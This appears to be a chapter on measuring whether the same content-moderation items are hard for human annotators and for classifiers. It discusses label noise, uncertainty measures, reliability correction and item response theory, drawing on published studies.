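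*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) finds that images that all annotators label the same way fall mostly in the easy-to-learn region. A later section covers results from other researchers' data maps of toxic language.

Removing low-confidence items often fails to improve a classifier, which is further evidence that many of them are not label errors. Shevchenko and Bruches removed 9% to 14% of the training items from three Russian datasets in this way. The retrained classifiers had F1 scores 0.002 to 0.059 higher than classifiers trained with the same number of random items removed, but never higher than a classifier trained on all the items.

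In one of the datasets, where the task was to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, 1,160 of the 1,234 removed items came from the rarer class, "unacceptable". Low confidence may partly reflect how rare a label is, since a classifier gives low probabilities to a class it has seen few examples of. In moderation data the rare class is usually "harmful", so comparing human and classifier difficulty over all posts may mostly measure the difference between harmful and harmless posts. It is better to make the comparison within the harmful ones.

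### Other measures that need the label

A forgetting event occurs when a classifier gets an item right after one epoch and wrong after the next. If c_e is 1 when the classifier is right after epoch e and 0 otherwise, the number of forgetting events is

$$F = \sum_{e=2}^{E} c_{e-1}(1-c_e).$$

The sarcastic remark has at least one, when its probability falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The threat and the recipe both have none, because the classifier always gets the threat right and never gets the recipe right. Anyone who uses the count to measure difficulty has to treat separately any items that the classifier never learned.

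Pointwise usable information, or PVI, measures how much the content of an item helps the classifier arrive at the label. To compute it, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train the same model twice. One copy, g′, sees the inputs and their labels. The other, g, sees an empty input every time, so it can learn only how common each label is. For an item x with label y that neither copy trained on,

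$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 \frac{g'[x](y)}{g[\varnothing](y)}.$$

If "harmful" and "harmless" are equally common, g gives each label a probability of 0.5. A harmful post then has a PVI of 0.94 bits if g′ gives "harmful" a probability of 0.96, and −3.06 bits if g′ gives it a probability of 0.06. A negative value means that the base rate alone would have been a better prediction than the one the model made from the post.

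Ethayarajh and colleagues found several mislabelled items among those with the lowest PVI. In one SNLI item, the statement that a woman is not laughing was labelled as following from a description of her laughing. PVI was also higher on average where more annotators agreed with the gold label, and it closely tracked the confidence axis of a data map. PVI estimates from different random starting points correlated at above 0.87 on SNLI. Estimates from different models correlated at above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, from which the models could extract much less information. The choice of classifier affects measured difficulty more when classifiers are weak at the task.

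PVI is easy to misread when one label is much more common than the other. If 3% of posts are harmful and the classifier gives a harmful post a 0.30 probability of being harmful, the PVI is high, at 3.3 bits, but the post would not be blocked at a threshold of 0.5. A harmless post given a 0.90 probability of being harmless is classified correctly but has a slightly negative PVI, because 97% of posts are harmless. Among harmful posts, the denominator in PVI is the same for every item, so PVI ranks them exactly as the classifier's probability for "harmful" does. The second model therefore adds nothing to the ranking for the difficulty covariance, which covers only harmful items.

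The approach is more useful for finding out why items are easy or hard for a classifier. In a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the text contained an average of 0.724 bits of usable information about the label. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds of the original amount. A hateful post that contains none of those words may therefore be hard for such a classifier but easy for a human.

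The failure rate across a pool of models is the most direct measure. With K classifiers and the right answer y*, it is

$$\hat m(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_k(x) \neq y^*].$$

This estimates m(x) itself if all K classifiers come from the training procedure in question, none was trained on x, and y* is the reference label. The standard error has the same form as for human labels, so it is 0.10 for an item that half of 25 classifiers get wrong.

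Published pools often mix classifiers produced by different procedures. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) used one pool of 25 classifiers, made by training each of five language models on five different portions of the data, and another of 24 small models of various sizes. Failure rates in these pools measure how hard an item is for many kinds of classifier, which may differ from how hard it is for the one a company runs.

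Mickus and colleagues also computed a mean-probability measure like gold-label confidence, the share of training checkpoints at which the models were wrong, and two measures of how early the models settle on the right answer. On both SNLI and MNLI, every pair of these label-dependent measures had a rank correlation of at least 0.9. The choice among them therefore hardly matters for ranking items, but it does matter for estimating a miss rate, because only the failure rate counts actual errors. The failure rate also depends on the classifier's blocking threshold. If a classifier gives a harmful post a 0.4 probability of being harmful, the post gets through at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3, while its gold-label confidence is the same either way.

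### Measures that need no label

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the probabilities a classifier gives the labels, calculated with the formula from the previous section. With two labels, it ranges from 0 bits, when the classifier is certain, to 1 bit, when the classifier gives both labels the same probability. Mickus and colleagues average predictive entropy over all the classifiers in a pool.

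Ensemble disagreement is the minority share computed over a pool of classifiers instead of human annotators. Like the human version, it can't distinguish an item that few classifiers get wrong from one that most get wrong.

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. It first uses labelled items to find a probability threshold at which the set of all labels above it contains the right one, say, 90% of the time. The size of a new item's set then measures the classifier's uncertainty, and the new item doesn't need a label. If the threshold is 0.3 and a classifier gives three labels the probabilities 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the set has two members.

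These measures agree with one another less than the label-dependent ones do. Mickus and colleagues found that average entropy and conformal set size ranked SNLI items almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.9, but both correlated less strongly with measures of disagreement within the pool (0.64 to 0.88).

Which measure is suitable depends on what a team wants to know and what it has access to:

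| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How often will classifiers trained this way get this item wrong? | Failure rate of repeated runs on items left out of training, scored against the reference label |
| Does the classifier now in use get this item wrong? | Its own verdict, scored against the reference label |
| Which training labels should someone check again? | Gold-label confidence or PVI |
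| Which new posts should go to a reviewer, before anyone knows the right answer? | Entropy, ensemble disagreement or conformal set size |

An outside auditor may see only a classifier's predicted labels. The auditor can count errors by comparing these with a sample of reference labels, but would need the classifier's probabilities to compute entropy and access to the training process to build a data map.

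### When a classifier is confidently wrong

For the threat in the example, the mean probability of 0.96 gives an entropy of 0.24 bits. For the recipe, the mean probability of 0.06 gives 0.33 bits. The sarcastic remark has almost exactly 1 bit. Entropy rates both the threat and the recipe as easy, although they are at opposite ends of the confidence scale. If the recipe were a coded insult, its entropy would still be 0.33 bits, and the classifier would let a harmful post through with low uncertainty.

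Mickus and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When they plotted a label-free measure against a label-dependent one, the points formed an upside-down U. Uncertainty was low both for items that nearly all models got right and for items that nearly all got wrong. Among items that most models got wrong, the two kinds of measure were negatively correlated, so more uncertainty went with less failure.

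Confident errors often come from shortcuts in the training data. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a very small language model on MNLI and examined 1,000 training items that it got wrong with high certainty. In 43% of them, the model had answered "contradiction" and the statement contained a negation such as "not" or "never". In another 43%, it had answered that the statement followed from the context, and the two shared at least five words. The model had learned that these features usually go with those answers and applied that pattern where it didn't hold. Larger models do this too. On a test made of statements that reuse the context's words without following from it, the small model was right 0.4% of the time and the larger BERT-base 27%.

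Many such errors would be easy for a human reader to avoid, and these lower the difficulty covariance. Errors that a classifier has learned from its annotators raise it, and measures of uncertainty miss those too. Larson and Leach found an example in their collection of scans, which includes placeholder pages whose only text is a notice that an image is not available online. These pages belong in none of the 16 categories, but most are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels classified all 54 placeholder pages in the test set as "advertisement". The pool's disagreement is therefore zero on all of these pages. Its failure rate against the original labels is zero on 43 of them and 100% on the other 11, which originally had a different label, although the classifiers are wrong about all 54.

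The coded insults from the previous section, which make up about two thirds of the joint misses in that example, would look just as easy. The annotators agree on them and the classifier's entropy could be close to zero, so a study that correlates disagreement with entropy would count them among the posts that both checks handle well.

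## How scoring both against the same labels can create a false match

Measuring difficulty by errors rather than uncertainty requires a correct answer for every item, but most datasets have only the majority label. That label is wrong most often on items that annotators disagree on. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would therefore be marked wrong most often on those items, and the same items would seem hard for both it and the annotators.

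### A faultless classifier that appears to fail

Suppose five annotators label each item. A fifth of the items are hard, and each annotator gets a hard item wrong with probability p = 0.4. On the other items p is 0.05. If the annotators err independently, the majority is wrong whenever at least three of them err:

$$P(\text{wrong majority}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

This comes to 31.7% for the hard items and 0.12% for the easy ones, and a classifier that is right about everything will disagree with the majority label at exactly those rates. The researcher sees only how the annotators split, and would find this:

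| Annotators' split | Share of items | Apparent error rate of a faultless classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 63.7% | 0.3% |
| 4 to 1 | 23.0% | 6.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 13.3% | 35.3% |

The correlation between the minority share and the classifier's apparent errors is 0.44. Because m(x) is zero for every item here, the correlation only reflects where the labels are wrong. In a real study, though, it would look like decent evidence that people and the classifier struggle with the same items.

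The annotators even score slightly better than the classifier. On hard items, 40% of their individual labels are wrong, but only 29.8% differ from the majority label, because each annotator's own vote helps to decide the majority. Gold-label confidence has the same problem as the error count, as the mislabelled recipe in the previous section showed.

Wrong labels distort miss rates most when harmful posts are rare, because mislabeled harmless posts then make up a larger share of the posts labeled harmful. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, works through a case with 1,000 items, of which 100 are positive. The classifier correctly classifies 80% of each class, and the reference labels are correct for 90% of each. If the positive items are harmful posts, the reference labels mark 90 of them as harmful, along with 90 of the 900 harmless posts.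 If the classifier's errors are independent of the reference's, it labels 90 of those 180 posts as harmless, so its miss rate appears to be 50% instead of the true 20%.

### A real mistake that disappears

Foody also considers the opposite case, in which the classifier repeats every mistake in the reference. The classifier is exactly as accurate as before, but it now appears to catch 170 of the 180 posts.

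| | True value | Errors unrelated to the reference's | Reference's errors all shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful posts missed | 20% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Share of all posts judged correctly | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Share of blocked posts that are harmful | 31% | 35% | 65% |

The reference and the classifier both fail to flag ten harmful posts, so the scoring counts all ten as correct. The count of joint misses would also leave out the coded insults from earlier sections for the same reason.

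Medical researchers face this problem when they compare one imperfect test with another. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example where a new test detects 80% of typhoid cases and the reference test only 50%. If the two tests' results have a 0.4 correlation among infected patients, the new test appears to detect 96%. It follows that 18% of infected patients get a negative result from both tests, and the comparison leaves out all of them.

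So scoring annotators and classifiers against the same labels can create a false match or hide a real one. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes.

### Which mistakes a classifier learns

Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* with simulated data, where they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, and corrupted the labels as a careless or biased annotator might. They then trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and scored it twice on the other 1,000, against the corrupted labels and against the true ones.

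When the errors were random, the network mostly did not learn them, because they had no pattern. It did better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, so ordinary scoring, which uses the corrupted labels, understated its performance. When the simulated annotator instead overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. With enough of this bias, ordinary scoring overstated the network's performance.

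The usual checks on annotation quality don't reliably catch the bias. Researchers often accept labels if Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is above 0.67 or 0.8. In the simulation, scores were inflated at kappa values in this range if the feature predicted the label moderately or strongly. If it predicted the label only weakly, inflation could begin above 0.8.

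Reidsma and Carletta suggest a check on items that two annotators label differently. If the disagreements are random, one annotator's label on these items should not help predict the other's. This check can't work with only two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", because when two annotators disagree, each one's label determines the other's. A team can still compare how often each annotator chooses "harmful", but this reveals only differences between annotators, not a bias they all share.

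Real annotation errors often fall between these two cases. In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) assume that annotators always agree on easy items and in effect flip a coin on hard ones. The errors are random, but they occur only on hard items. If these items cluster near the boundary between the two classes, as they may, a chance surplus of one label can shift the boundary and make the classifier mislabel easy items nearby. For a classifier that minimises its training errors, the share of easy items affected shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of training items, N, grows. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, they could not rule out a share of about 1%. For the voted perceptron, an older and widely used learning method, they found that the share might not shrink at all.

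These are worst cases for simple linear classifiers, but *Difficult Cases* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2014) later found a mild version in real data. Twenty annotators judged whether words in a text were related in meaning to earlier words. A classifier trained only on items with near-unanimous labels was right on 78.1% of near-unanimous test items. Adding the divisive items to the training data reduced this to 76.4% but raised accuracy on divisive test items from 64.3% to 65.4%. Divisive training items can thus cause errors on items that people find clear, and those errors lower the difficulty covariance.

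### Getting reference labels from other people

The most direct remedy is to get the reference labels from other people who have more time or information than the annotators had. They might see the whole conversation around a post, for example, or know the slang. This is the only remedy here that can reveal a mistake shared by all the annotators and the classifier. It is also the most expensive, because specialists have to label a large random sample.

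Asking specialists to check only the posts where the classifier and the majority label differ saves money. It identifies cases where the classifier was right but was counted as wrong, but it misses posts where both are wrong. In Foody's example with shared errors, the two differ on 100 posts. Specialists would find the majority label right on all 100, and the apparent miss rate would stay at 5.6%.

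The new labels also need to be very accurate. For the same classifier, a 2% error rate in these labels would still make the miss rate appear to be 29% instead of 20% if the errors were unrelated to the classifier's. When harmful posts are rare, specialists should therefore take particular care before confirming that a post is harmful.

Statisticians have methods that correct for errors in a reference, but most assume that those errors are unrelated to the classifier's. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several of these methods in simulations, and all performed poorly when the errors were related, the case that matters most for joint misses.

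### Splitting the annotators

A team that can't afford specialists can split its annotators randomly into two groups. One group's majority answer becomes the label for scoring the classifier, and the other group's answers are used to measure how hard each item is for people. One annotator's chance mistake then can't both raise the measured disagreement and make the label more likely to be wrong.

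Splitting the annotators removes only a small part of the false match. If ten people label each item in the earlier example, five in each group, the faultless classifier's apparent errors still correlate with disagreement at 0.36, compared with 0.44 before. Items that confuse one group also confuse the other, so the labels are still wrong most often where members of the second group disagree with each other.

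The method also needs more labels. A team with only five per item might use three to set the label and two to measure difficulty. But a majority of three is wrong on 35.2% of the hard items, and two annotators give only a coarse measure of difficulty because they can only agree or disagree.

Swayamdipta and colleagues partly did this by comparing each annotator with the majority of the other four, so no annotator was scored against their own vote. But they still measured the classifier's confidence against a label that came from all five, so the two measures were not independent.

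### Using uncertainty instead of errors

Entropy and the other label-free measures from the previous section avoid scoring against wrong labels. They are easy to compute if the team can see the classifier's probabilities. If the faultless classifier is also certain about every item, its entropy is always zero and the false match disappears.

A classifier trained on unreliable labels may learn how unreliable they are. Suppose it recognises the hard items and gives the right answer a probability of 0.68 on each, because that is how often the majority label was right on such items in training. Its entropy is then 0.90 bits on hard items and close to zero on easy ones, which closely matches human disagreement, but it makes no errors at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier's uncertainty here is about what annotators will say rather than whether the post is harmful.

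Label-free measures miss confident errors, as the previous section showed. They are still worth reporting alongside label-dependent measures, because a match that appears only in the label-dependent ones may come from the scoring. Mickus and colleagues found that label-free measures correlated more weakly with human disagreement, though confident errors could also explain that.

### Reporting items without an agreed answer separately

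When annotators disagree on an item, an "error" may mean only that the classifier chose the minority label. A team can report results separately for items annotators agree on and items they don't. For the disputed items, it can report the share of annotators who chose the same label as the classifier, and leave out error rates until someone has settled the correct answer.

This has few drawbacks, but some hard items will end up among the agreed ones by chance. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) calculated how many there could be, again assuming that annotators flip coins on hard items. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, up to 13.8% of the agreed items could be hard, at 95% confidence. With a third annotator, about 850 items would be unanimous, and the limit would fall to 7.7%. They recommend testing classifiers on agreed items and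 publishing this estimate with the results.

That is sensible advice for comparing two classifiers, but it is riskier for estimating how often both checks miss the same post, because many of those misses are likely to be on items that divided the annotators. A team that reports results only for items the annotators agreed on could conclude that both checks work well simply because it has set aside the posts they tend to miss.

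Some datasets are released without these items. Swayamdipta and colleagues note that SNLI's development set omits items on which no label won a majority, which somewhat biases their measure of agreement. With five annotators and three labels, a 2–2–1 split has no majority. This happens 37% of the time if the annotator pool is evenly divided among the three labels, but only 0.6% of the time if 90% of the pool would choose one label and the rest are evenly divided. The filter therefore removes mostly hard items. The evenly divided items that remain look more settled than they are, because each happened to get a majority. Leaving out the hardest items usually makes a real correlation look weaker, and it makes both checks look more accurate than they would be on live posts.

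### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random noise in either measure also weakens a correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to estimate what the correlation would be without the noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{rel}_h \times \mathrm{rel}_m}}.$$

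Here rel_h is the reliability of the human measure and rel_m is the reliability of the classifier measure. If the observed correlation is 0.30, rel_h is 0.5 and rel_m is 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.30/√(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.45.

A researcher can estimate rel_h by splitting the annotators into two random halves, computing difficulty from each half and correlating the results. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full group's measure is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of one third gives a reliability of 0.5. For the classifier, the correlation between two training runs gives the reliability of a single run.

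The corrected value can be very unstable when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a researcher should report the observed value and both reliabilities alongside the corrected value.

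More seriously, the formula assumes that the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other. That assumption fails when the same votes determine both the minority share and the label used to score the classifier. *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid* (Nimon, Zientek and Henson, 2012) gives an example with a true correlation of 0.50 and a reliability of 0.8 for each measure. Unrelated noise would reduce the observed correlation to 0.40. Related noise adds 0.10, and correlations between noise and true values add another 0.08, so the observed correlation is 0.58. The formula then raises this to 0.725, further from the true value than the uncorrected figure.

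Collecting more items doesn't remove the bias, as Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) show in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*.

This can go badly wrong with the faultless classifier, where the reliability of the minority share is 0.48. Retraining the classifier would reproduce the same apparent errors, so their reliability would seem to be 1, and the formula would raise the false correlation from 0.44 to 0.64. With separate groups of five annotators, and the reliability of the errors measured against a fresh set of labels (0.27), the formula raises the correlation from 0.36 to 1.0. The noise is now unrelated, as the formula requires, but the corrected figure reflects how closely annotator disagreement tracks how often the majority is wrong, which is perfectly in this example and has nothing to do with the classifier.

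The difficulty covariance needs no such correction. Unrelated noise increases the variance of each measure, which lowers the correlation, but it averages out of the covariance. A team can therefore estimate the joint miss rate from a few judgments per post, as long as it has enough posts, accurate reference labels and reviewers who had no part in setting those labels.

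## Giving people and models the same test: item response theory

Exam boards have long had to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the people who answered it. If 60% of candidates get a question right, the question may be easy, or the candidates may be good. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each item from one table of right and wrong answers. Researchers have fitted these models to people and neural networks that took the same tests, and checked whether the same items were hard for both.

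### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. For a test-taker with ability θ and an item with difficulty b,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A test-taker with ability θ = 1 has a 50% chance of getting an item with difficulty b = 1 right. The chance is 27% if b = 2 and 88% if b = −1. The human difficulty h(x) is the chance of a wrong answer, 1 − P, averaged over the abilities in the pool.

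The Rasch model is most useful when people answer different items. Suppose only experienced reviewers (θ = 2) judge post A, which has b = 1, and only new reviewers (θ = 0) judge post B, which has b = 0. The experienced reviewers get A right 73% of the time and the new ones get B right 50% of the time, so A looks easier although it is harder. If both groups also judge enough of the same posts, the model can correct for this. When everyone answers every item, the model adds little, because its estimate of b depends only on how many test-takers got the item right and so ranks items exactly as their error rates do.

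Some items separate strong and weak test-takers better than others. A second parameter, the discrimination a, describes this:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Suppose two items have the same difficulty, b = 1, but different discrimination, a = 0.5 for the first and a = 2 for the second. A test-taker with θ = 0 has a 38% chance of answering the first correctly and a 12% chance on the second. With θ = 2, the chances are 62% and 88%. The first item is therefore easier than the second for weak test-takers but harder for strong ones. If discrimination varies a lot, people and classifiers can rank items differently just because one group is more able.

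If an item's discrimination is near zero, ability hardly affects whether a test-taker gets it right. Negative discrimination means that better test-takers do worse on the item, which often happens when the answer key is wrong.

Extra parameters can allow for lucky guesses and for slips by strong test-takers, but they make the estimates less stable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tried a version with four parameters per item. It placed questions that no language model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale, so they went back to the Rasch model.

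### Why the two scales don't line up

The Rasch formula uses only the gap between θ and b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change its predictions. Researchers usually fix the zero point by setting the average ability of the test-takers to zero. An item with b = 0 is then one that an average person has an even chance of answering correctly if the formula was fit to people, or an average classifier if it was fit to classifiers.

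Suppose a post has b = 0.5 for people and b = −1 for classifiers. These two numbers alone don't show whether the post is unusually easy for classifiers or the classifiers are 1.5 units better at every post. The size of a unit can also differ between the groups, for example if the software sets the spread of ability to 1 in each. Shifting or stretching either scale doesn't change a correlation, so researchers compare the two sets of difficulties by correlation, usually Spearman's rank correlation.

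However, a correlation doesn't reflect how often each group fails. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of harmful post. People miss 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of them, and a classifier misses 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but people and the classifier miss the same post only 1.5% of the time, compared with 1.25% if their misses were independent. The rank correlation can therefore be high even when the difficulty covariance is small.

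### Items that are harder for one group than for the other

An item shows differential item functioning if test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of getting it right. Exam boards check for this to find unfair questions. For instance, a maths problem that relies on the rules of baseball may be harder for students who have never seen the game than for others who are equally good at maths.

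An analyst tests for this by giving both groups the same items, matching people and classifiers by overall score, and comparing their success on each item. If 73% of people with θ = 1 get a post right but only 27% of classifiers with θ = 1 do, the post is two units harder for classifiers than for people of the same overall ability. A correlation summarises the whole test in one number, whereas this analysis identifies the posts that are unusually hard for one group, which are the posts where the other group is most likely to help.

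The method can only find differences in difficulty relative to the rest of the test. If every post were one unit harder for classifiers, the analysis would attribute this to lower ability and flag nothing. The method also needs many classifiers, because each gives only one answer per post. A team with one classifier can instead group posts by type, such as sarcasm or coded insults, and compare the classifier's ability on each type with people's.

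### From a human scale to a crowd of networks

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, applied the theory to natural language inference. They took 180 sentence pairs from SNLI. The five original annotators had agreed unanimously on half of the pairs and split 4 to 1 on the other half. Lalor, Wu and Yu collected nearly 1,000 new answers for each pair from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and graded them against the dataset's label.

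The researchers dropped items that fitted the item response model badly or barely separated good test-takers from poor ones. This left 76 of the 90 unanimous pairs but only 48 of the 90 split ones. Dropping these items makes sense for building a test, but comparing human and classifier difficulty requires the split pairs they removed.

The answers also pointed to three separate abilities, one for each label, so the researchers built separate scales and placed a neural network on them. The network was right on 96.5% of the unanimous pairs where the statement followed from the context, but this put it only at the 45th percentile of the human test-takers. It was right on just 78.9% of the split pairs where the statement contradicted the context, which put it at the 96th percentile. Compared with people, the network was much better at contradictions, which its accuracy alone would not have shown.

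In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested whether difficulty for people predicts errors by neural networks. They used the same 180 pairs and added 134 phrases from film reviews, which 1,000 workers had rated from very negative to very positive. They trained three kinds of network on 100 to 500,000 examples for inference and up to 75,000 for sentiment. All three were more likely to be right on items that were easier for people, and extra training data helped most on the easy items.

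For two of the three networks, more training data lowered the odds of success on the hardest film phrases. Lalor and colleagues suggest that these phrases may be more subjective. Their decision to count "neutral" ratings as positive may also have contributed. A mildly negative phrase that many workers rated neutral would then look very hard for people. One such phrase called a film a sleepy afternoon rental that gets the job done. As the networks improved, they may have learned the usual reading of such phrases, which was then scored as wrong.

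In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), Lalor, Wu and Yu trained 1,000 LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, on each task. They fitted one Rasch model to the networks' answers and another to the answers of about 1,000 people, then compared the two sets of item difficulties.

| Comparison | Inference | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| People and LSTMs | 0.41 | 0.33 |
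| People and a stronger type of network | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If difficulties are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.41 means that human and LSTM difficulty scores put two random items in the same order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores from two halves of the human sample would do so about 96% of the time. Noise in the human scores is therefore far too small to explain the gap, which must come mostly from the networks or how the researchers trained them.

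The items whose difficulty rankings differed most between people and LSTMs did so for different reasons. One context described two dogs playing in snow, and the statement was that a cat sleeps on the floor. The dataset's label was "contradiction". This was the easiest item for the LSTMs but ranked 168th for people, because many workers chose "neutral". Both scenes could be true at once, so those workers may have understood the item but not known the dataset's convention, which the LSTMs could learn from its labels.

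By contrast, a film review consisting of little more than the name Anthony Hopkins was the ninth easiest phrase for people, who know the actor's reputation, but only the 103rd easiest for the LSTMs.

### What the corrupted labels may have done

To get networks of widely varying ability, the researchers trained each one on a random subset of the training data and replaced some of its labels with wrong ones. If nearly all the networks had given the same answers, it would have been hard to rank the items. But this also changes what "difficulty" means, since an item can look hard only because networks trained on few examples or many wrong labels fail on it. Its classifier difficulty m(x) for a properly trained system may be quite different.

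The corruption was also random, whereas annotators' mistakes often follow a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta's simulations showed that networks are mostly unaffected by random label errors but learn patterned ones. Adding random errors may have lowered the correlation by diluting any mistakes the networks would have learned from the annotators. It may also have raised the correlation by causing the networks to make enough errors on moderately hard items to rank those items properly. Refitting the Rasch model to only the networks trained on intact labels would show which effect was larger.

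### Difficulty as rated by experts

Later studies use many more models, but some replace human errors with ratings. Kordi and colleagues collected answers from more than 4,000 language models to each of six sets of test questions and estimated a Rasch difficulty for every question. They compared these difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, the length of the question or answer, and the number of reasoning steps. Most rank correlations were weak, below 0.3 in absolute value. The number of steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one set of maths problems but at −0.08 in another, though the second set contained only problems from its hardest level and so had less variation to explain.

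When the researchers refitted the Rasch model with a random quarter of the language models, the ranking of questions barely changed (a correlation of at least 0.998), so unreliable estimates are not the reason.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. This may well be true, but school grade mostly reflects when schools teach a topic, and a long question can be easy. One third-grade question, which was in the hardest tenth for language models, asked what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. We can't tell from its grade how many third-graders would get it wrong, which is what h(x) describes.

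In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 language models answer 2,000 maths problems. Each problem had a difficulty level on a scale designed for human competitors, although language models had apparently assigned the levels. Average accuracy tended to be lower at harder levels (rank correlation −0.52). But this figure is calculated from only ten averages, one per level, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight.

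Across individual problems, the rated level correlated at 0.34 with both the error rate and the Rasch difficulty. The two measures gave almost the same result because every model answered every problem. *RIDE* also describes two problems with equal accuracy but Rasch difficulties of 0.60 and 0.78, and attributes the difference to which models solved them. But the Rasch model gives problems with equal accuracy the same difficulty when every test-taker answers every problem. The difference more likely comes from the 400 simulated test-takers that the researchers added, or from imprecision in the fit.

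### Whether stronger models fail where people fail

In the 2019 comparison, the stronger type of network matched people better, and Lalor and colleagues expected more advanced networks to match them better still. Correlations are a poor way to test this, because they shrink when a model rarely fails. If a model gets a share q of items wrong, and those are exactly the items that are hardest for people, its rank correlation with human difficulty is only

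$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3q(1-q)}.$$

This is 0.87 for a model that fails half the items, 0.52 for one that fails 10%, and 0.17 for one that fails 1%. A falling correlation may therefore just mean the model has improved.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used exam questions with difficulties based on real students' answers. They first asked 21 language models to predict how hard each question would be for students. The average rank correlation between the predictions and the students' results was 0.28. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5, for example, reached 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44. The models also agreed more with one another than with the students.

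These predictions are weak evidence about m(x). For most of the models, a model's predicted difficulty was barely better than chance at identifying the questions it got wrong. A model can misjudge what students find hard and still fail on the same questions as they do.

Li, Chen and colleagues therefore also fitted a Rasch model to the language models' own errors. The table gives the results for each exam. "Hard for students" means the hardest third of the questions, and "easy for students" means the easiest third.

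| Exam | Rank correlation with students' difficulty | Hard for students, but over 90% of models right | Easy for students, but most models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

As the last two columns show, many questions that were hard for students were easy for the models, but there were almost no questions that students found easy and most of the models got wrong. On the medical exam, over 90% of the models solved three quarters of the questions, which left few errors to correlate with difficulty for students. This asymmetry matters when two checks are run in sequence, because a classifier that fails only where people also struggle adds little where people are already reliable.

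Other tasks do have items that are easy for people and hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared people and models on the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players form words from seven letters and must use one of those letters every time. The human results came from 10,000 players per puzzle, some of whom may have used the site's hints. The rank correlation between players' and models' misses ranged only from 0.28 to 0.30 across four Qwen models of different sizes. It was higher for GPT-5-mini (0.41) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.42), which also found far more words than the Qwen models.

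About 91% of players found the word "data", but 94% of the 39 model configurations missed it. "Papa" and "ammo" showed similar gaps. Tuck and Verma suspect that models rely too much on common letter patterns. But most configurations missed most words, so a high miss rate partly reflects low overall ability. A test for differential item functioning would separate the effect of low ability from any difficulty models have with "data" in particular.

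### A frontier model on puzzles that people fail

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) provides the most informative recent comparison. Each of its 200 test puzzles gives three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word, and the solver has to name the word. Three people attempted each puzzle, and 54% of their answers were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 88.8% of the puzzles at its maximum reasoning setting. It solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people got wrong.

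Sol failed nearly six times as often on the puzzles that all three people got wrong as on those that all three got right (27.5% against 4.7%), so human difficulty still seems to matter for such a model.

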